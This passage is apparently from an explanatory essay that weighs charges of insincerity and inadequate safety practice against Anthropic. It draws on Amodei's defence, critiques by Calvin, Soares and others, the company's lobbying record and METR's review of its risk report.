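Those documents support part of the case. Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while trying to remain at the frontier, and it weakened its pledges. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained, though it is fairer for smaller changes, such as the unexplained removal of radiological and nuclear risks.

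Anthropic's record on lobbying is mixed. In 2024 it sought changes that softened a California safety bill, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The next year it supported another California bill, SB 53. A leaked draft of a federal bill, which Anthropic shared with Congress in 2026, would have overridden parts of state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as stronger than an existing proposal in some ways, weaker in others and not clearly better than passing nothing.

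### Amodei's answer

Amodei had answered similar charges in October, after Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, the dropped promise to pause and the draft bill. Calvin also cited a letter telling Congress that the hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, which Anthropic later withdrew.

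Amodei described the spending as ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that the company could have handled the letter and the bill better. He mainly argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it is at the frontier, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". He then gave his own list of things that had cost the company money, including support for SB 53, strict biology filters, its dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

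Mowshowitz accepted that these choices were expensive but thought that Anthropic had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons. He concluded that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

### Insincerity and inadequacy

The statement accuses Anthropic of both insincerity and inadequate practice, which need different evidence. Showing insincerity requires signs that its leaders don't believe what they say or that they hide facts that would damage the company's image. Its practice is inadequate if too much risk remains, even if everyone at the company means well.

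*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic hid non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and dropped them only after the public had criticised OpenAI for something similar. Such concealment would bear directly on whether the company's commitment to safety is sincere, although the post is contested and relies partly on former employees' accounts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, has said that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. But her main complaint is that the company worries about distant catastrophes and neglects the everyday harms of chatbots. That is a criticism of its priorities, which could be sincere even if they are wrong.

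Nate Soares, one of the signatories, makes both charges in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He describes an interviewer asking Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei responded by talking about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been criticising Anthropic. Coxon almost immediately rejected that account. According to Fortune (2026), he had said that both Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Amodei's evasive answer is fair grounds for criticising his candour, but it is weak evidence that he doesn't believe the warnings he gives elsewhere.

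Soares is more persuasive on whether a company is doing enough. He is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but he argues that people who do so have an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to force them into it. By that standard, being somewhat more careful than OpenAI or xAI is not enough.

Amodei's list of sacrifices is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic is insincere, since a company that cared only about its image could have avoided many of them. But the list doesn't show that Anthropic is doing enough, because what a company gives up for safety doesn't measure how much danger remains. To show that, Anthropic would need to demonstrate that its safeguards will hold as its models become more capable. METR looked for such evidence in the company's risk report and did not find enough.
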